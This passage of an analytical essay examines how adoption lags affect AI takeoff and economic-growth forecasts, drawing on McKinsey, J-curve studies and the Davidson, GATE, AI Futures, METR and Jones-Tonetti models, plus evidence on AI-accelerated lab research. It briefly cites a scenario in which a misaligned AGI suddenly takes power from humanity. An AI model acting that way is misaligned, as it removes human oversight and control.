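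But only 37% of all respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI. McKinsey calls this essentially unchanged from the previous survey, for which PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* gives 39%. Meanwhile, 80% of respondents who used AI in their own jobs said it had made them more productive.

The earnings question can miss growth in AI's contribution, since a company where it rose from 1% of earnings to 4% would count as a yes in both years. But the share of "high performers", which attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and also report significant value from it, stayed at about 6%.

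Nearly three-quarters of these high performers had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits the idea that companies gain from AI by redesigning their work, but there were only 92 high performers, and companies that were already doing well may have had more money and better managers for a redesign. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells advice on redesigning companies.

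Running costs offset some of the gain from AI. One in five respondents to the McKinsey survey said these costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The later figure is still small next to a developer's salary, but spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

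Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, goes further than McKinsey. Peck quotes his view that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to large American companies outside technology, where revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat. Those two figures don't prove that the payoff is zero, because both can stay flat if competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers through lower prices.

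### The productivity J-curve

A company may also be benefiting from AI in ways its accounts don't show. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this problem in a 2021 paper on the "productivity J-curve". A new general-purpose technology needs *complementary investment*, meaning spending on training, data, software and reorganisation, before it yields a return. Much of what this spending creates is intangible, and statisticians don't count a better way of working as output, as they would a new machine.

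Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $200,000 of goods a year. For two years it takes five of them off their usual jobs to redesign its operations around AI. Annual sales fall from $20 million to $19 million, so measured productivity falls by 5% to $190,000 per worker. But the redesign is valuable too, and if statisticians counted it as $1 million of output a year, measured productivity would not fall.

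In the third year all 100 return to production, and the new methods raise sales to $22 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 16%, from $190,000 to $220,000. This overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on two years of investment that never appeared in the figures. Over time, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

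This explanation is hard to test because a technology that never pays off would produce the same dip. A firm that reports large spending and no gain might be at the bottom of the J-curve, or it might be wasting money. To find out which, researchers have to follow adopters long enough to see whether their productivity recovers.

### Early AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied manufacturers, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 and performance data on tens of thousands of businesses. The AI it covered came before ChatGPT and included systems that inspect products for defects by camera. Such AI was still uncommon. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found, in a mandatory survey of about 28,500 factories, that 22.8% used any AI in 2021.

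At first, factories that used more AI were less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in the researchers' index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used), after controlling for many other differences between factories. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI itself, gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had enough AI expertise, and the researchers do not consider it typical.

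McElheran and colleagues think most of these losses were real, whereas the original J-curve argument emphasizes investment that statisticians fail to count. AI users built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older factories did worst. Many had abandoned structured management practices that used to work well for them, which accounted for about half of their lost productivity.

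Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger factories, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. These figures cover only businesses that survived, which makes the recovery look better than it was. The data also don't show the exact year each factory adopted AI, so the researchers could not say how long the dip lasted, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

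The dip from generative AI may be shallower, because a chatbot disrupts an office less than a machine-vision system disrupts a production line. The finding about older factories may apply better to offices, because those factories did worse through changes in management, which an office can also get wrong.

### Danish workers and their wages

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for effects of chatbots on workers' pay and hours. In late 2024, 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces answered a survey. They came from 11 occupations where chatbots should be most useful, such as software development, accounting, journalism and teaching. The researchers linked the answers to official records and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

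Researchers found that chatbots had no effect on average earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out an effect larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they had become much more productive. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at the same rate as others.

Employers' efforts made a large difference to how much workers used chatbots. Where employers did nothing, about 40% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained workers to use them, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily. In those workplaces, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

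Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking what the AI had written or drafting rules for its use. About 17% of users in workplaces with active employers had taken on new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere.

The paper updates *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which concluded from the same surveys that the economic impact was minimal. The new version puts more weight on the reorganisation of work, which Humlum and Vestergaard compare to the trough of a J-curve. It also reports that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other workers, but too few switched to affect the average.

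Pay and hours are indirect evidence about output. A worker can produce more without getting a rise, and the benefit would then appear in the firm's profits. The researchers could not check this because their financial data on firms ended in 2022. Their data on workers end in December 2024, before most of the coding agents in the American studies came out. The result is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on Danish pay over two years, but it can't show how later systems have affected Danish firms.

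### Firms and projects with fewer obstacles

A firm that builds its work around AI from the start has no old process to redesign. The results for newer code and younger factories suggest that such firms should gain more. Anthropic is an extreme example. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that some of its engineers no longer wrote any code and that AI's productivity benefits there were "really unambiguous".

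Even so, Amodei guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of only 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. A company would get about 18% if coding made up 30% of its work and AI doubled the speed of that part. Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law, which describes this arithmetic, and expected the gain to keep growing as Anthropic removed the remaining obstacles. His figure is a guess, and he has a product to sell, but that gives him little reason to make the figure so low. Anthropic's tenfold annual revenue growth is less informative because it mostly reflects demand for AI, not how efficiently the company makes it.

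Single projects can go much faster. Developers using AI reportedly took eleven days to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in the programming language Rust. Rewriting a program of that size in another language is normally slow. If that account is right, coding was nearly the whole task, so the ceiling of 1.43 from the earlier example doesn't apply.

But a port is an unusually favourable case. The new program only has to do what the old one did, and automatic tests can compare the two. Customers can keep using the program much as before. Few projects at an insurer are like this, but moving an old payment system to a modern language is one example. Finishing that port in days could remove one obstacle to using AI elsewhere in the company.

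### Agents that do the integration work

Agents could shorten the rollout if they can write the connections between systems, fill in security questionnaires and prepare staff training. Suppose the insurer's rollout takes eighteen months, four of them spent connecting data. If agents connect the data ten times faster, the rollout takes 14.4 months. If they also cut purchasing and the legal and security reviews from six months to two, it takes 10.4 months. The other eight months go to training, redesign and testing, which depend more on people and on waiting for results.

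A second tool should take the insurer less time, since it can reuse its contracts, data connections and approval rules. The lag should therefore shrink with experience, but it doesn't disappear. The Pentagon already had a working AI platform when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for it, and staff still waited nearly seven months.

None of the studies above timed a company's rollout with and without agents doing the integration. The McKinsey finding on in-house software suggests that some firms now avoid part of the purchasing process, but they have to test and maintain the software they build. Demirer and colleagues, however, found that autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside the programmer raised them by 20%, which together account for the total increase of about 30%. Agents that work alone, the kind most likely to take over integration, had therefore added little to releases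 by the time of the study.

The best evidence that AI can clear a bottleneck comes from the company with the doubling target. Late in the study, it began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them. Careful human review never returned to its earlier speed, so the company gained by deciding that fewer changes needed it. A software firm can make that decision quickly and by itself, but the insurer would have to convince its regulator, and perhaps a court, that nobody had to read the claim.

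## How takeoff forecasts represent adoption

Most takeoff models leave out obstacles like the insurer's security review and its thirty-year-old payment system. A forecast of economic growth needs to account for such obstacles, but a forecast of when a laboratory will build superintelligence may not.

Forecasters can predict only what AI will be able to do and leave out adoption. They can add a fixed delay between when a system becomes available and when people use it. Or they can assume a limit on how fast firms and governments absorb change, however quickly new systems arrive. The delay and the limit lead to very different forecasts.

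### A delay compared with a limit

Suppose the capability of the best AI systems doubles every four months, so it grows eightfold each year. If everyone takes twelve months to start using a new system, the systems in use are one-eighth as capable as the best. Their capability still grows just as fast, as revenue did in the earlier calculation.

Now suppose organisations can use new systems immediately but can absorb only one doubling a year. The best systems still improve eightfold each year while the systems in use improve twofold, so the ratio between them quadruples every year.

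| Years from the start | Best systems | In use, with a twelve-month delay | In use, with a limit of one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 64 | 8 |

The limit leaves a smaller gap than the delay for the first eighteen months and a larger one after that. By the third year, organisations under the limit are using systems as capable as the best ones from two years earlier. In this example, the limit works like a delay that grows by eight months every year. Repeated surveys would be needed to show whether firms were falling further behind, because a single survey could only measure the gap at one point in time.

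A fixed delay leaves the growth rate alone only if the best systems would improve at the same speed whether or not anyone used them. Takeoff models usually include recursive self-improvement, and a delay inside that loop slows everything. Suppose capability rises at a speed proportional to the capability of the systems that researchers are using, and would double every four months if they used each improvement at once. The growth rate g then satisfies

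g = 2.08 × exp(−gL)

Here L is the researchers' delay in years, and 2.08 is the continuous annual growth rate that corresponds to a four-month doubling time. Capability doubles about every 4.6 months with a one-month delay, and about every 9.5 months with a twelve-month delay. A year's delay at an insurer would not slow capability growth in this way unless the laboratory needed the insurer's money or data.

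### Davidson's compute-centric model

The best-known takeoff model is one Tom Davidson developed for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Davidson counted as cognitive any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, and weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020.

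His central quantity is the *effective compute* in the largest training run, meaning the amount of computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

E = S × H × D

E is effective compute, the product of S, H and D. S is the quality of the software, H is how much computation a dollar buys, and D is the dollars spent on computation for the run. Because the three are multiplied, their growth rates add up to the growth rate of E.

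Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of the tasks. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. In a simple version of the model in which nobody uses AI to speed up research, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap takes eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully raises this to about twelve years. Letting AI automate research and production then cuts it to about five.

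He also ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, some of which made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the median date for full automation was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a separate document, gives 3.6 years and 2045.

Davidson assumed no lag between developing AI and deploying it, but he allowed for reorganisation when he defined his milestones. By his definition, AI can "readily" automate a task only if the switch would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. The insurer's eighteen-month rollout would fail this test, but it would pass if agents cut it to 10.4 months. The definition affects which systems meet the milestones, but it adds no time for firms to make the changes.

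Takeoff also looks shorter because early AI that fits awkwardly into existing jobs doesn't count towards the 20%, which moves the starting milestone later and closer to the final one.

Davidson adjusted his results using his own judgement rather than simulating a lag. If firms are slow to use early systems, those systems contribute less to research and investment, which delays AGI and slows takeoff. But firms may need to reorganise more to use weak AI than strong AI, in which case the lag shrinks as capabilities grow. He generally made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for slow deployment within AI research, the time people need to change jobs, and extra work such as gathering data. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump suddenly.

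| Percentile | Takeoff in the simulations (years) | Takeoff in Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The two adjustments shift the median in opposite directions, so it hardly changes, and their main effect is to widen the range. Someone who expects slow deployment but thinks a sudden jump is unlikely would keep only the 30%, which would raise the median to nearly four years.

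Davidson argued that adoption lags matter less for takeoff than they might seem to. He expected AI research and chip production to adopt AI quickly because they don't deal with the public, and so face fewer rules and fewer distrustful customers. In his model, world output funds training runs, so slow adoption elsewhere could slow AI development by reducing economic growth, but the effect is small. If growth rose from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run would grow only four percentage points faster. By comparison, Davidson expected the share of the world's computation used for that run to triple each year for a while once investors realised what AI was worth.

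Leaving out deployment lags matters much more for Davidson's economic figures. In the median results, world output doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. He notes that the omission makes these growth rates too high.

### From capability to impact

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff, which includes economic takeoff. He thought impact takeoff was probably more important but harder to forecast, and his measures of it leave out various possible delays.

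The time between two milestones in actual use equals the time between them in capability, plus the adoption delay at the later milestone, minus the delay at the earlier one. The table applies this to a three-year capability takeoff. The last row has a limit on the pace of adoption instead of a delay. AI already does 20% of tasks at the start, and its share can rise by at most five percentage points a year.

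| Assumption | Year AI does 20% of tasks | Year AI does 100% of tasks | Impact takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-year delay throughout | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Delay that shrinks from four years to one | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Limit of five points a year | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A steady two-year delay gives people two more years to prepare, but everything then changes as fast as it would have without the delay. If the delay shrinks over time, the economy can look almost unchanged until most of the impact arrives at once. In an extreme case the report describes, regulations prevent almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power from humanity.

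Davidson therefore expected AI's impact to grow more slowly than its capability overall, though much of the impact might come abruptly after AI surpassed humans. He also thought AI might be able to kill everyone before it was adding $10 trillion a year to world output. If so, people who waited for AI to show up in economic statistics would have waited too long.

### Epoch AI's GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of AI development with a model of the world economy. Investment pays for computing power and research, which let AI do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested. Users can change the assumptions in an online playground and see how automation, consumption and growth respond.

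In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can automate depends on effective compute. Once AI has started to automate more than it does today, and until it can automate everything, that share is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀)(1 − log₁₀(T/C)/Δ)

C is the effective compute behind the best system, including gains from thinking longer on each task. T is the effective compute needed to automate every task. Δ is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between the start of this process and full automation, and f₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start. If f₀ is 10% and Δ is 4, AI can automate 55% of tasks when C is a hundredth of T, and 77.5% when C is a tenth of T.

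The formula has no term for the time since AI became able to do a task. As soon as C is large enough, the model's "social planner" can hand the task to AI if the benefits exceed the costs. This planner is an imaginary decision-maker who directs investment for the whole world to maximise long-run consumption, so purchasing departments and lawyers don't have to approve the change.

GATE limits how fast the economy can build things by making computing power and other capital disproportionately more expensive to add quickly. This limits absorption, but it applies to chips and buildings, not working habits. Users can also choose whether people who lose their tasks to AI move immediately to other work or never work again. Epoch AI says this choice usually has only a modest effect on growth.

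A user could imitate a one-year adoption lag by raising T. If effective compute were growing tenfold a year, a tenfold increase in T would delay every level of automation by a year, or longer if the lost output reduced investment. But the model would then understate what AI could do in the meantime. Raising Δ without changing T wouldn't work, because automation would start earlier.

Slow adoption also affects the model's starting point, f₀. Epoch AI chooses f₀ so that computing spending as a share of world output is the same in the model as in reality. If firms leave much of AI's potential unused, their low spending will look like low capability.

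In 2023, Davidson took an AI market worth $10 billion to $100 billion as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. By his figures, automating 1% would add about $500 billion a year to world output. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly $135 billion a year by the autumn of 2026 if unconfirmed reports are right, would correspond to about 0.3%. But if firms were using only a tenth of the AI they could profitably use, the share AI could readily automate would be nearly 3%. Like Patel's inference from low revenue, Davidson's doesn't separate what AI can do from how much firms use it. Revenue can also understate how much AI adds to output.

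Epoch AI lists other omissions from GATE. The model leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which may make its growth forecasts too low. It also leaves out rules that might reserve work for human judges or lawyers, which may make the forecasts too high. GATE's results are best read as what could happen if cost and construction were the only obstacles.

### AI 2027 and its replacement

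Two forecasts supported the *AI 2027* scenario, and neither depended on customers adopting AI. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading AI company will internally develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that this would happen in March 2027 and estimated the time from then to superintelligence. Their median was about one year, with wide margins of error.

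A delay inside the laboratory could directly change either date, but a delay at an insurer or a hospital would not. A superhuman coder speeds up research only after the laboratory trusts it with internal code, gives it computing power and finds a way to check its work. In the earlier example, a one-month delay of this kind lengthened the doubling time by about a sixth.

In December 2025 the group replaced both forecasts with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did, largely because the group now expects AI to help less with research before that point. That change concerned how useful AI would be inside laboratories and had nothing to do with slow adoption by customers.

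METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on one uncertain number, which determines whether AI systems' "time horizon" grows faster than exponentially. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, uses this horizon to measure progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a system can complete half the time. According to METR, changing the number can move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

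A simple calculation shows how one number can have such an effect. Suppose AI needs fifteen more doublings of its time horizon, and the next one takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the fifteenth comes after five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it comes after two years and eight months. If each takes 10% longer, it comes after ten and a half years.

Leaving out a year or two for adoption is a minor fault in a forecast of when AI will automate coding if the forecast's range spans 21 years. METR's own model of the automation of AI research also leaves out adoption, and METR uses it to forecast when that automation will happen, not the takeoff that might follow.

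Adoption does matter when forecasters predict AGI by extrapolating the revenue of AI companies, a method Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered alongside their own. Companies earn revenue only after customers buy their products. If customers are consistently a year behind the technology, a forecaster who expects AGI when revenue reaches a certain level will predict it a year too late. If an absorption limit holds revenue back, the error will grow with time.

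### Weak-link growth models

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, start from the economy and not from computing power. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper whose March version supplies the figures here, treat output as the result of many tasks that all have to get done:

Y = Z [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), where Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ

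Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and αᵢ is the task's importance. Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and labour assigned to the task, and aᵢ and bᵢ are what one unit of each can produce. Z covers other sources of productivity. The sum replaces the paper's continuous range of tasks. σ is the elasticity of substitution from Demirer and colleagues' model, applied here to tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, so the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output.

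Firms in this model give a task to machines whenever

aᵢ/r ≥ bᵢ/w

where r is the cost of a unit of capital and w is the wage. They switch at exactly the moment when the two costs are equal. Nobody waits for a budget or a union agreement, so the model has no adoption lag either.

Its slow growth comes from the weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

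(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 1% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. They also consider cognitive work worth a third of GDP. Automating all of it this way would raise output by a little under 20% if σ is 0.3, raise it by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks corresponds to a σ of about two-thirds, which would multiply output by 2.25. The two models can therefore produce very different growth forecasts even though neither includes an adoption lag.

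Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. When they base the model on the history of American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income could not actually happen, and the model produces it only because its equations have no remaining constraint.

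The paper has since changed, and its fastest scenario now reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026). The blogger still thinks this is too slow and expects at least 30%, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. If he is right, adding a realistic adoption lag to everyone's models would not resolve the disagreement.

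### Adoption hidden in the history

Firms in Jones and Tonetti's model adopt automation without delay, but the data behind the model include substantial adoption delays. To find out how quickly past automation happened, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated at different dates. They told it to take into account the fraction of farms that had automated a task. The estimates therefore combine the time it took to invent a machine with the time it took for people to buy it.

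By this measure, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, or about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. The earlier table's limit of five points a year is more than seven times this historical rate, although it looks strict next to a three-year capability takeoff.

The speed of automation has a very large effect in the model. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is roughly

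Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the annual improvement in what people can do without machines, which they set at 0.5%, x is the proportion of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the current growth rate of total output, about 3%. In their baseline case, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero. Growth then explodes if Φ is above 1 and, if Φ is below 1, settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. In private business x is 1.7%, which puts Φ just below 1, and in computers it is about 4%, which puts Φ at about 2.

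With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1%, long-run growth would be 19% a year, although the economy would approach that rate extremely slowly. If slower adoption cut x from 1.7% to 1.4% and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 0.83 and long-run growth about 5%. A small change in how fast firms hand over tasks can therefore greatly change long-run growth while hardly affecting the next few decades.

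These results depend on a chatbot's estimates of industrial history, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the estimated automation rate, the minimum annual advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The simulations are more useful for showing how weak links work than for predicting growth in a given year.

The private-business version in effect assumes that AI will face delays like those that slowed the adoption of tractors and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view. The computer version instead uses the record of one unusually fast industry. Neither version tests what would happen if AI improved as fast as it does in Davidson's model while firms adopted it only as fast as they adopted earlier technologies.

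Jones and Tonetti's equation also treats a task that AI can't do the same as one that nobody has let it do. In both cases a person still does the work, and output is the same. But a more capable AI removes only the first obstacle. If a law requires a human judge, judging would remain a weak link even if an AI could decide every case correctly.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward. Growth can't speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker needs to break only one. His example is somebody using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

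### Where leaving adoption out is justified

Forecasters can safely ignore adoption if the people who must adopt AI are the people building it and they adopt it quickly. The table applies these two conditions to each forecast.

| Forecast | How it treats adoption | Effect of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| When a laboratory will automate coding or build superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Leaves it out | Small for customers' delays; possibly large for delays inside the laboratory |
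| When AI could readily automate 20% and 100% of tasks (Davidson) | Adds no lag; counts only tasks that firms could reorganise within a year | Fairly small if AI research and chip production adopt quickly |
| World output in the same model (Davidson) | Leaves it out | Growth comes too early and looks too fast |
| Automation and world output (*GATE*) | Leaves it out, but limits how fast the economy adds computing power and capital | Gains come too early; present capability may look too low |
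| Output growth (Jones and Tonetti) | Gives firms no lag, but measures past automation with its lags included | Depends on whether AI spreads faster than earlier machines |

None of these models includes a fixed delay that users can adjust, so their builders have not shown how its length would affect the results. Readers can add customers' delays to most of the capability forecasts afterwards without changing the rest of the model. This doesn't work for the growth forecasts, because delayed income would also reduce the investment that drives later growth.

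Even a pure capability forecast can go wrong if its author treats it as a forecast of the economy. The claim that "AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks" describes what organisations could do within a year if they made it a priority. They may not make it a priority, and the law may not let them.

### The forecasts and the record so far

The adoption predictions in *AI 2027* are hard to score because the result depends on what counts as adoption. The scenario was more than a year too slow if the Pentagon's adoption is dated from its contracts, but about right if it is measured by how many of the department's staff were using AI.

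The faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate, but Thompson described recent growth as average. Growth could still rise if AI makes other industries improve as fast as the computer industry, but this has not yet started to happen.

The data don't show whether a delay or a limit describes adoption better. The share of American work hours in which people used generative AI rose by about 28% a year between 2024 and 2026, which might reflect a strict limit on absorption. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have more than quadrupled in less than a year, which would be impossible if every customer faced such a limit. A few heavy users absorbing AI much faster than everyone else could explain both growth rates. Ramp's payment data suggest this, because the top spenders spend far more than the median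 firm. A model with one lag or one limit for the whole economy would not capture that difference.

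## Whether AI research can speed up without wider adoption

AI laboratories use AI more heavily than almost anyone else, and they don't need a customer's permission to use it in their own research. Slow adoption by firms and government offices will delay the economic takeoff. Whether it also delays the capability takeoff depends on whether laboratories can improve AI with AI alone or also need money or experience that only outside users can supply.

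### How much laboratories use their own AI

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Each engineer was also merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

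An eightfold rise in code output is surprising if coding was only part of the job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that when the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, output can at most double. Anthropic's engineers far exceeded that, so either they found good uses for much more code or a lot of the new code is worth less than the old.

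The share of code also doesn't show who decided what to build. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) notes that in the same index Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work but completes none of it autonomously.

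OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

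### Evidence that research has sped up

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying results for released and unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees.

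The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

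Anthropic earlier found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. METR's result is closer to that finding than it looks, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is less than a doubling. But METR also says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

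There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate of 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Outsiders also have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

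The acceleration is clearest in three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October and which nobody outside Anthropic could use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that laboratories can use a model long before anyone else adopts it.

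Naam, writing before METR published, drew a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's records. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes, OpenAI's models finished without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about fifteen minutes, and the July figure was no better. In METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks of about three hours, twelve times as long. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

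Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's records measure what AI can do alone, while METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. An assistant can save a researcher much of the day even if the researcher has to correct it every 15 minutes.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A laboratory might double its pace and then get no faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of chips. Their condition is

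r × p × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, p is the proportional increase in research effort that one more ECI point brings, and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, so p has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

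To estimate p, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI coding tools. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points over roughly the same period. This implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point, which is too low, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is an overestimate. The table repeats their calculation with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

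| Assumed productivity gain | Increase per ECI point (p) | Strength of the loop (r × p × c) | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |

Naam's own estimate is that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, which is near the top of this range.

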